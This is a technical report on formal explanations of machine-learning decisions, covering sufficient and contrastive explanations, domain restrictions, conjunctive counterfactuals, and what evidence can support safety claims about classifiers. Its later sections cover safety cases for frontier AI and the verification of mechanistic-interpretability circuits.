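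Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding a reason if another one covers all of its inputs and more. For example, if a classifier outputs "yes" for all women, "she is pregnant" adds nothing to "she is a woman". If two reasons cover exactly the same inputs, they keep only one. This shortens the list of reasons, but deciding whether a sufficient set passes the coverage test is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is presumably harder than checking sufficiency.

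The shorter lists also break the duality. In the five-feature example with x₁ = x₂, {1} and {2} cover the same inputs, so we must drop one of them. If we keep {1} and {3}, their only minimal hitting set is {1, 3}. But {1, 3} isn't contrastive in this domain, because feature 1 can't change unless feature 2 does.

Cooper and Amgoud also consider using a dataset as the domain. Sufficiency claims can then be checked quickly by going through the inputs one by one, even without access to the classifier's internals. But the claims hold only for the inputs in the dataset. Suppose a dataset of animals includes mice and eagles but no platypuses. "It feeds its young milk" may then be sufficient for "mammal", and "it lays eggs" for "not a mammal". A platypus does both, so at least one of these claims must fail for it.

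### A second model that recognises realistic inputs

Nobody can write down rules for which arrays of pixels are photographs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) instead uses a second classifier, the context indicator, to define the domain. It accepts inputs that resemble those the model is meant for ("in distribution") and rejects the rest. A set of features is then sufficient if every completion that the indicator accepts gets the instance's class. It is contrastive if it has a witness that the indicator accepts. For a model that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, a completion that looks like a cat no longer counts against a sufficiency claim.

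To check a witness, we now have to run the indicator on it as well as the classifier. But finding a witness, or proving that there is none, can become much harder, even if the classifier reads only one feature. Take a classifier that outputs "yes" exactly when the feature z is 1, and an instance in which every feature is 0. Let the indicator be a neural network that accepts an input if z is 0 or if the other features satisfy a formula f. An accepted input then gets "yes" exactly when z is 1 and the other features satisfy f. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when f is unsatisfiable, so checking sufficiency is at least as hard as checking that f is unsatisfiable.

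Amir and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the indicator is a neural network, explaining a decision diagram or a perceptron becomes as hard as explaining the network. For both models, deciding whether at most k changes can flip the class goes from polynomial-time to NP-complete, and deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most k features becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For decision diagrams, counting the completions that change the class goes from polynomial-time to #P-complete.

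A simpler indicator doesn't always make the problem easier. Finding the fewest changes that flip the class is NP-complete even when both the classifier and the indicator are perceptrons. The proof uses the same selection problem that was used to show hardness for ensembles of two linear models.

Decision trees avoid this problem because we can attach a copy of the classifier to every endpoint where the indicator accepts, which gives a single tree of manageable size. Amir and colleagues state the same result for decision diagrams in general, but this seems too strong, because when branches can rejoin, deciding whether two diagrams can both output "yes" for the same input is NP-complete.

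The indicator is also only an approximation, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge, and recognising unrealistic inputs is often harder than the original classification task. A solver searching for a witness can return any input the indicator accepts, including one accepted by mistake, so the witness may look like noise to a person. If the indicator wrongly rejects some genuine images, a verifier may prove a set sufficient even though one of those images is a counterexample. Rerunning the same indicator can't reveal either mistake.

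### A limit on distance

The verification tools in the previous section restricted the domain in a third way, by letting each free pixel change only slightly. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define this kind of restriction as allowing only inputs within a distance ε of the instance, using any of the usual distance measures.

This turns sufficiency into a question about robustness. An adversarial example is an input that lies within ε of the instance but gets a different class, so a set X is sufficient exactly when every adversarial example changes at least one feature in X. Any adversarial example is also a witness for the set of features it changes. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) builds on the same connection.

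In an example by Huang and Marques-Silva, three features can take any real value. The class is 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1), which has class 1. Without a distance limit, changing any one feature alone can flip the class, so the only sufficient reason is {1, 2, 3}.

Now suppose ε is 1 and distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. If x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3, which is below 4, so the class stays at 1 and {1} is sufficient. It is also contrastive, because lowering x₁ to 0 flips the class. If ε is 3 instead, x₂ can rise to 4, which brings x₂ + x₃ to 5 and changes the class to 0. Raising x₃ to 4 has the same effect, so {1, 2, 3} is again the only sufficient reason.

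The duality holds at every distance if both lists use the same ε and the same distance measure. A larger ε never removes a contrastive set, but it can add new ones, which may make old ones non-minimal. Suppose two features range from 0 to 1, the instance is (1, 1), and only (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0) get another class. If each feature can change by at most 0.5, the only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}, and the sufficient reasons are {1} and {2}. If each can change by up to 1, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}, and the only sufficient reason is {1, 2}. Huang and Marques-Silva claim that the number of sufficient reasons never falls as the distance grows, but in this example, which is based on one of theirs, it falls from two to one.

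A distance limit lets any complete tool for finding adversarial examples compute explanations, as long as the tool can hold chosen features fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva used Marabou to explain decisions by 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, at three inputs per network. Exact methods without a distance limit had handled only networks with a few tens of neurons. They tried limits of 0.05 and 0.1, and the wider limit took longer because there was more space to search.

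The checker must compute a witness's distance from the instance, using the agreed measure. This is easy, but a limit on distance can admit unrealistic inputs and exclude realistic ones. A photograph with a little noise in every pixel may be close to the original without resembling anything a camera would produce, while a second photograph of the same object, taken from one step to the left, may be far outside the limit.

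A tight limit can also make a sufficiency claim trivial. In the five-feature example with the full domain, at least two features must change to flip the class. If we measure distance by the number of changed features and allow only one change, the empty set is sufficient. This means the decision is robust to a single change, but it doesn't show which features the classifier relied on. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that efforts to deliver locally robust models are misguided, but still recommends robustness tools for computing explanations.

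### From one witness to a region

However we choose the domain, a witness doesn't show how the model classifies nearby inputs. The earlier perceptron scores loan applications as 2 · income + savings − 3 · debt, with each feature between 0 and 10, and approves scores of at least 5. An applicant with income 4, savings 2 and debt 3 scores 1, so it declines her application. Reducing only her debt to 1.5 would raise the score to 5.5, so the changed input is a witness for {debt}. But if paying down the debt reduces her savings to 1, she scores 4.5 and the perceptron still declines her application.

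The conjunctive counterfactual explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues attach a sufficiency guarantee to the witness. Such an explanation has three parts: a set Y of features to change, a witness y that gives their new values, and a set S of other features that must keep the instance's values. They call S the support. The guarantee is that every input that meets these conditions gets another class:

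∀x ∈ D: (xᵢ = yᵢ for every i ∈ Y, and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) → k(x) ≠ c

To guarantee a particular class q, we replace the last condition with k(x) = q. As with a contrastive explanation, Y must be minimal.

The applicant can get a useful guarantee if the witness reduces her debt to 0. With an income of 4, she then scores at least 8, whatever her savings. If her income could also vary, she might have no income or savings and score 0. So Y is {debt} and the support is {income}. If her debt falls to 0 and her income stays at 4, the perceptron will approve her application.

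Every contrastive explanation can serve as Y, because we can always put all the other features into the support. The guarantee then covers only the witness itself, which adds nothing. To get a smaller support, Ignatiev and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Find a contrastive explanation Y and a witness y, and note the witness's class q.
2. If the witness only narrowly gets class q, look for a better one that changes the same features.
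3. Fix every feature at the witness's value. Then go through the features outside Y and free each one if those still fixed guarantee class q. The features outside Y that remain fixed are the support.

Step 2 matters because a narrow margin leaves little room for other features to vary. With a debt of 1.5, the applicant would have to keep both her income and savings fixed, so the guarantee would cover only that one input.

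Step 3 doesn't need to test the features in Y, because every set sufficient for the witness's class q contains all of them. Suppose some sufficient set A left one out. An input with the witness's values on A and the original instance's values everywhere else agrees with the witness on A, so it gets class q. But it differs from the instance in only some of the features in Y, so a proper subset of Y would be contrastive, which contradicts the minimality of Y.

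That argument requires the mixed input to be in the domain, but a restriction can exclude it. In the five-feature example with x₁ = x₂, the set {1, 2, 3} is a contrastive explanation with witness (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Fixing features 1 and 3 at 0 already guarantees plus, because feature 2 must then also be 0. The construction still gives a true guarantee here, but it includes a feature the guarantee doesn't need.

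The guarantee is itself a sufficiency claim, so one run of the model can confirm the witness but not the whole region.

### How much the guarantees cover

Ignatiev and colleagues computed these explanations for the same 3,755 decisions, from 21 datasets, that they had used to test the counterfactual tools. Every computation finished within the five-minute limit. The sizes, percentages and times below are averages before any improvement to the witness.

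| | XGBoost | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features in the support | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Guarantees covering only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |
| Time | 2.1 s | 0.31 s |

For XGBoost, this took less than three times as long as finding a contrastive explanation alone, which averaged 0.8 seconds.

The share of free features overstates how much the XGBoost guarantees cover, because the models don't use some of the features. On the promoters dataset, 98.3% of the features were free, but the model used only one of the 58, and that one had to change. On average, 48.9% of the features that the models used were free.

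For the neural networks, more than one in five guarantees covered only the witness. Choosing witnesses with wider margins reduced that share to 11.8% and raised the share of free features to 22.2%. Results varied widely between datasets. On the shuttle dataset, 66% of guarantees still covered only the witness, even with wider margins.

The researchers also compared their method with explanations built from all the nearest inputs of another class, which they call closest-world explanations. The earlier classifier outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1 or if feature 3 is 1. For the instance (1, 0, 0), the nearest inputs with output 1 are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the closest-world explanation is that the output would have been 1 if feature 2 or feature 3 had been 1. This covers both of the smallest changes but gives no guarantee for inputs farther away. A conjunctive explanation covers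 only one of the changes, but its guarantee can extend to distant inputs. For example, if feature 3 is set to 1, the output is 1 whatever the other two features are.

Listing all the nearest inputs can take a long time. The comparison used only the XGBoost models because their thresholds divide each feature's range into finitely many intervals, while a neural network may have infinitely many nearest inputs. Even with these models, 428 of the 3,755 computations reached the five-minute limit. The median time was 2.2 seconds. The average was 51.9 seconds, but the true average is higher because this figure counts the 428 unfinished runs as five minutes each. Among the 3,327 completed cases, the median was 19 nearest inputs, but one decision had 17,697.

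A user could instead take an input from a tool such as DiCE and compute a sufficient reason for its class. Ignatiev and colleagues did this and found that for 22.6% of DiCE's inputs with XGBoost, the sufficient reason left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. In those cases, the user could have kept that feature's original value and still reached the new class. With Wachter's method, this was true of 99.2% of inputs.

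## Which kind of explanation can a safety claim rest on?

Some safety claims are about every input of a certain kind. For example, an aircraft controller should never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Other claims are about what is possible, such as that a car's braking decision can respond to its pedestrian sensor. One witness is enough to prove that something is possible. A witness can also refute a claim about every input, but supporting one takes a sufficient set or an equally strong guarantee.

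### Four claims and how to check them

A claim about every input combines a condition P on the input with a condition Q on the output. In the notation of *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, with f for the network, it is

∀x: P(x) → Q(f(x))

An input that meets P but whose output fails Q refutes the claim that every input meeting P has an output meeting Q. Sufficiency claims have this form. P requires the features in X to have the same values as in the instance, and Q requires the output to be the instance's class.

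| Claim | What establishes it | What refutes it | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input in this region gets the unsafe output | A sufficient set for a safe class, if its completions include the whole region | One input in the region that gets the unsafe output | To accept, check a proof about every completion. To reject, run the model once. |
| This decision does not depend on this feature | A proof that all the other features together are sufficient | A witness that changes only this feature | To accept, run the model on every value of the feature, or check a proof if there are too many. To reject, run it once. |
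| At least k features must change to flip this decision | Sufficient sets with no hitting set smaller than k | A witness that changes fewer than k features | To accept, check a proof for each set and confirm that no smaller set hits them all. To reject, count the changes and run the model once. |
| This decision can respond to this feature | A witness that changes only this feature | A proof that all the other features together are sufficient | To accept, run the model once. To reject, run it on every value of the feature, or check a proof. |

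Suppose plus is the unsafe output of the five-feature decision list, and the instance is again (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which gets minus. No input with x₃ = 1 gets plus, because {3} is sufficient. At least two features must change to flip the decision, because {1, 2} and {3} are disjoint sufficient sets. For example, changing only feature 1 or only feature 4 doesn't flip it.

By the table's test, this decision doesn't depend on feature 1. But changing features 1 and 3 together flips it, while changing feature 3 alone does not. To rule out this kind of influence too, a developer has to show that the feature is irrelevant, meaning that no sufficient reason contains it. Irrelevance is hard to prove or refute. An auditor can refute it with a contrastive explanation that contains the feature, but a witness doesn't prove that the explanation is minimal.

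The claim that a lender's model never uses an applicant's sex is stronger, because it covers every applicant. It is also easier to refute, since two applications that differ only in sex but get different decisions are enough. To prove it, a verifier can join two copies of the model into one network and check that they always give the same decision when their inputs differ only in sex. The copies must be joined because VNN-LIB, the standard query language for verifiers, can refer to only one network at a time. Even if the claim is proved, the model might still infer sex from other features, such as first names.

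### When only one mistake is dangerous

A sufficient set guarantees that the class stays the same, which may be more than a safety claim needs. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises traffic signs. Mistaking a stop sign for "no passing" is a minor error, but mistaking it for "60 kph" could kill someone. Verification tools such as VeriX guard against every other class at once, so the closest alternative, "no passing" in this example, limits what VeriX can guarantee.

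With their tool, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous class. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a switch to that class, then searches for the longest run from the top of the ranking that can safely vary by up to ε. A run is safe if the lowest possible score for "stop" stays above the highest possible score for "60 kph". In an example with 16 features, all 16 together fail the test, as do the first eight, but the first four pass, and further tests show that the first five pass and the first six fail. This binary search works because a shorter run is always safe if a longer one is.

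Wang and colleagues distinguish explanations of fragility ("if only these features had changed, the decision would have flipped") from explanations of resilience ("even if these features change, the decision stands"). ViTaX produces explanations of resilience. In this report's terms, the pixels it holds fixed are a sufficient set for "not 60 kph", within ε.

The guarantee is narrower than that wording suggests. The test compares only two scores, so a third class could overtake both, and the network might no longer recognise the stop sign. The guarantee also holds only if the pixels outside the run keep their exact values. To claim that no small change to the whole image can produce "60 kph", the developer would need all the pixels to pass the test together.

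### Many witnesses do not add up to a guarantee

Suppose an auditor finds 500 contrastive explanations for one declined loan application, and every one includes the applicant's income. If the list is complete, the duality theorem implies that {income} is a sufficient set, because it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. The lender would then decline her as long as her income stayed the same. But if the auditor missed a contrastive explanation consisting of her debt alone, {income} is not sufficient.

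To rule out a 501st explanation, the auditor has to show that no input flips the class while leaving her income unchanged. This is the original sufficiency claim, so the 500 witnesses haven't made it easier to prove.

The same applies when a developer collects inputs that produce unsafe outputs and retrains the model until they no longer do. Rerunning the model on those inputs confirms the repairs but doesn't guarantee safe outputs for any other input.

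### How much one sufficient reason covers

A sufficient reason does provide a guarantee for many inputs, and we can count them. In the five-feature example, {3} covers 81 of the 243 inputs and {1, 2} covers 27. Both reasons cover nine of the same inputs, so together they cover 99.

These happen to be all the inputs that get minus, because the first instance meets both conditions that lead to minus. The instance (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) also gets minus, but its only sufficient reason is {1, 2}, so even a complete explanation of that decision covers only 27 of the 99 inputs. The other 144 inputs in the domain get plus. If plus is unsafe, a safe decision can be explained perfectly even though most of the domain is unsafe.

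Coverage shrinks quickly as a sufficient reason fixes more features. In the study by Shih and colleagues, the shortest sufficient reasons for the Republican's classification fixed nine of his 16 votes. If every vote is yes or no, each of these reasons covers 128 of the 65,536 possible voting records. All 30 of his sufficient reasons together cover at most 3,840 records, or about 6%.

One reason to care about minimality in safety claims is that a shorter explanation guarantees the decision for more inputs. Marques-Silva describes a decision tree with five yes/no features in which the path for one instance tests all five. If that path is used as the explanation, the guarantee covers only one of the 32 possible inputs. But the feature set {3, 5} is a sufficient reason for the same decision, and it covers eight. Marques-Silva also prefers short explanations because people can keep only a few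 concepts in mind at once.

For neural networks, a limit on distance usually makes the region even smaller, as in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026). A guarantee for a whole system must cover every input the system may receive, not just a region built around a single decision.

### Single pixels that exposed a shortcut

Contrastive explanations are better suited to finding faults. In Ignatiev and colleagues' study of real and fake digits, these explanations highlighted the grey pixels that the image generator had left at the edges of some fakes. The classifier had 100 trees and labelled 80% of the test images correctly.

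The researchers first examined the model with two standard methods. XGBoost's importance scores, which are the same for every image, highlighted a blob of pixels that covered much of the picture. SHAP's scores were specific to each image but still scattered. Both methods marked some pixels at the edges as important without showing why.

They then mapped the pixels that appeared in contrastive explanations of each size. For a genuine 6, the map of single-pixel explanations included many of the edge pixels the other methods had highlighted. The map of two-pixel explanations included many of the pixels SHAP had marked in the middle of the image, which could flip the decision only in pairs.

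One such edge pixel refutes the claim that the model classifies this image by the shape of the digit alone. It also refutes the claim that at least two pixels must change to flip the decision.

A witness proves that the decision responds to an edge pixel, but it doesn't prove the grey-pixel explanation, which is that the model learned this response from the generator's flaw. The researchers plausibly inferred that explanation from the fakes. The maps they describe in detail come from individual images, so the maps don't show how many decisions the edge pixels could flip.

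The developer could respond by cropping the images before training. A model that never receives the edge pixels can't depend on them, so that claim would be true by construction. But the new model might have learned another shortcut, and the old contrastive explanations can't rule that out.

A second experiment was more reassuring. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish 3s from 5s, and it classified 97% of the test images correctly. For a 5, the single-pixel explanations included most of the pixels that the standard methods had marked as important, many of them in a band across the upper middle of the image. The two digits differ mainly in their upper part, so the model seems to rely on a sensible part of the image. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because the researchers stopped after 2,000 contrastive explanations per image and may have missed a strange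 one. The model also has a weakness wherever these pixels are, since changing just one can make it classify a 5 as a 3.

### Guarantees, useful answers and failure rates

Researchers in formal explainability want guarantees where mistakes could do serious harm. Marques-Silva argues against using explainers that ignore the model's internals, or scores based on Shapley values, in fields where a failure could be catastrophic. Part of his evidence concerns Anchor, a popular tool that samples inputs to find features that supposedly settle a decision. A logic-based checker tested Anchor's explanations of boosted-tree decisions on five datasets. On the lending data, 3% of the explanations were insufficient, compared with between 80.5% and 99.7% on the other four datasets.

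One objection is that the checker treated every combination of feature values as possible. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and reports that later tests with background knowledge were less damning on average. Another is that Anchor looks for sets that are nearly sufficient, while the checker would reject a set for a single exception in a million completions. In reply, he cites an earlier study that estimated how often the class changes when the features in an explanation keep their values, and found the risk significant.

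Bassan and colleagues show how sampling can mislead even when a model looks transparent. A neural additive model is an additive model whose functions are small neural networks. Users normally interpret it by plotting each network's output at sampled points. In one example, only feature 1 appears to have a negative output in the plots, so fixing feature 1 seems to guarantee a positive decision. But the samples miss the lowest output for feature 2, which is negative enough to flip the decision.

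Bassan and colleagues concede that methods that provide guarantees for general neural networks are still limited to relatively small models, and they propose changing the model instead. For an additive model, their algorithm uses a verifier to bound how far each feature can push the total towards the other class. It narrows these bounds only until the features have a clear order, then finds a smallest sufficient set by binary search through that order. The number of further verifier calls this search needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features. The method works because no feature affects another's contribution, which also means these models can't represent interactions between features. Bassan and colleagues describe combining accuracy with efficient guarantees as a central challenge for future work.

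Others, including Ignatiev and colleagues, hold that contrastive explanations may serve the people affected by a decision better, because they are shorter and fit the questions people usually ask. This argument is strong when a lender has declined someone's application. A list of seven facts that guaranteed the refusal gives the applicant little to act on, but knowing one fact that could reverse it if changed might help her.

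The argument doesn't extend to a regulator who wants to know whether the lender's system is safe or fair, because a contrastive explanation covers only one possible change to one applicant's file. It can still be evidence against the lender. If the witness changes only the applicant's postcode, she can show the regulator proof that her postcode affected whether she got the loan.

A third group accepts statistical evidence. They can argue that a deployed system's inputs come from some distribution, and that its failure rate on this distribution is what matters. If a million samples produce no failures, the earlier bound puts that rate below about 3 in a million, even for models far too large for a verifier. If we insist on proof, we have to either do without such models or deploy them without any agreed standard of evidence.

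A failure that is rare per request can still happen often. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could meet this limit and still fail 300 times a day. The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples, so it doesn't cover an attacker, who searches for failures and can repeat one indefinitely after finding it.

These objections rule out statistical evidence for some claims but not for others. If the claim is that the model wrongly declines fewer than one applicant in 10,000, a representative sample with known correct answers is the right evidence, and a sufficient reason for one decision would be nearly useless. If the claim is that no small change to a stop sign can make the network classify it as a 60 kph sign, no finite sample of images is enough. Developers go wrong when they present evidence for the first kind of claim as support for the second.

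### Who should carry the burden of proof?

In many cases nobody can settle a universal claim, because the verifier runs out of time and the auditor finds no counterexample. The developer can then deploy the system if the auditor has to prove it unsafe, but not if the developer has to prove it safe. The burden of proof therefore matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is for large neural networks.

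Several proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, make developers responsible for justifying the safety of their systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called in September 2026 for safety cases before frontier training runs.

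The asymmetry between the two kinds of claim supports placing the burden of proof on the developer. An auditor who is right that a system is unsafe can prove it with one input, while a developer who is right that it is safe may have no short proof. This could suggest that the auditor should carry the burden, as in the verification competition, where a tool that claims a violation must produce one, but an input that is easy to check can be very hard to find. An auditor's failure to find one may only reflect a short deadline, a small budget or restricted access to the model, and the developer often controls that access. A rule that treated this failure as proof of safety would reward developers for making audits difficult.

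Under the proposals, developers would have to show that a system is "acceptably safe" or "safe enough", which is weaker than "safe on every input". *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, and statistical evidence can help support a claim about risk. This weaker standard avoids the main objection to putting the burden on developers, which is that they can't meet it for large models. Requiring proof that no input ever produces an unsafe output would in practice ban these models. However, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither kind of explanation can determine that.

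One example is enough to prove a claim of possibility, such as a developer's claim that an emergency-stop signal can change a controller's action. An auditor who wanted to prove the opposite would have to show that no value of the signal changes the action. But the developer's example is easily mistaken for evidence that the signal will always change the action, and people who rely on an emergency stop need that stronger claim.

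The developer can state each claim in a form that a single input could refute, and provide the best available evidence for it. The auditor, given access to the same model, can then look for such an input. Both sides have to agree beforehand on which inputs the claim covers, or the developer could dismiss any counterexample as unrealistic.

### Claims about circuits inside a network

The same questions arise when researchers explain a model by its internal parts instead of its input features. In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers replace the outputs of everything outside it with fixed values, such as zeros or averages (called patching), and check whether the network's output stays roughly the same. A developer might argue that a model can no longer behave in some dangerous way because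 they have disabled the circuit responsible. This argument holds only if the circuit accounts for the behaviour on every relevant input.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define this as a universal claim. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the network with everything outside the circuit C patched. For a region Z of inputs and a tolerance δ, the claim is

∀z ∈ Z: ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

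A circuit that passes is like a sufficient set, but consists of neurons or filters instead of input features. A single input for which the outputs of the full network and the patched copy differ by more than δ refutes the claim that the circuit passes. To prove the claim, Hadad and colleagues join the two networks at a shared input and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than δ.

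They searched for circuits by removing components one at a time. One version kept a removal if the outputs stayed close on a batch of three images. The other kept it only if the verifier proved that the outputs stayed close under every small change to those images. The researchers then used the verifier to test whether the first version's circuits also held under all of those changes. The table gives averages over about 100 batches for each network.

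| Network | Components | Circuit size, three images | Held throughout the region | Circuit size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

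Most circuits that matched the network on the three images failed to match it on some nearby input. Certified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took minutes instead of less than a second. The values used to patch the components outside the circuit also matter. A separate test let those components take any values they could have on nearby inputs, and circuits found by patching with zeros or averages passed in only 33% to 63% of cases.

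These results are a reason not to generalise from three images, but they don't discredit statistical evidence in general. A circuit counts as a failure here if any nearby input breaks it, however rare such inputs are. A larger random sample could have caught the common failures and put an upper limit on how often the others occur.

The certified claim also has limits. For the three classifiers, the tests compared only the score of the correct class. The other scores could differ by any amount, so a certified circuit might still choose a different class from the full network. When the researchers made the region five times as wide for the digit network, none of the circuits found from three images held, and the certified circuits averaged 28.8 of the 31 components, which is too close to the whole network to explain much.

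Circuits also lack a property that made sufficient sets easy to minimise, because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In an example by Hadad and colleagues, a network adds up the outputs of its components and returns 1 if the total is odd. The first component outputs x₂, the next two both output x₁, and the rest cancel each other out. The two copies of x₁ also cancel, so the full network outputs x₂, and the first component alone is a faithful circuit. Adding the second component makes this circuit unfaithful, and adding the third makes it faithful again. An algorithm that starts with all three and removes one at a time can't remove any of them without making the circuit unfaithful, so it never finds the circuit with just one.

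Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a circuit if the patches come from a sufficiently rich set. In that case, a version of the hitting-set duality holds. The counterpart of a contrastive set is a "blocking set", a group of components that, when patched, makes the outputs differ too much for some input. One input and one patch are enough to show that a group is blocking, and a collection of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of every faithful circuit. On 50 images of digits, no circuit they found was smaller than this bound.

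However, the theorem requires that any values components have on different inputs can also occur together on a single input. An ordinary network violates this condition if any later neuron's value varies, because the earlier neurons determine the later ones. Certified circuits are still faithful when the condition fails, but the proof that they are minimal no longer applies.

All four networks are tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The traffic-sign network is the largest, with about 273,000 parameters, calculated from the layer sizes that Hadad and colleagues list. Kimi K2, an open language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than three million times as many. Tools for explaining input features have handled larger networks than these, but with many timeouts. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still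 limited for state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve. Until then, evidence that a circuit accounts for a language model's behaviour has to come from tested inputs, so a single new prompt can refute the claim.
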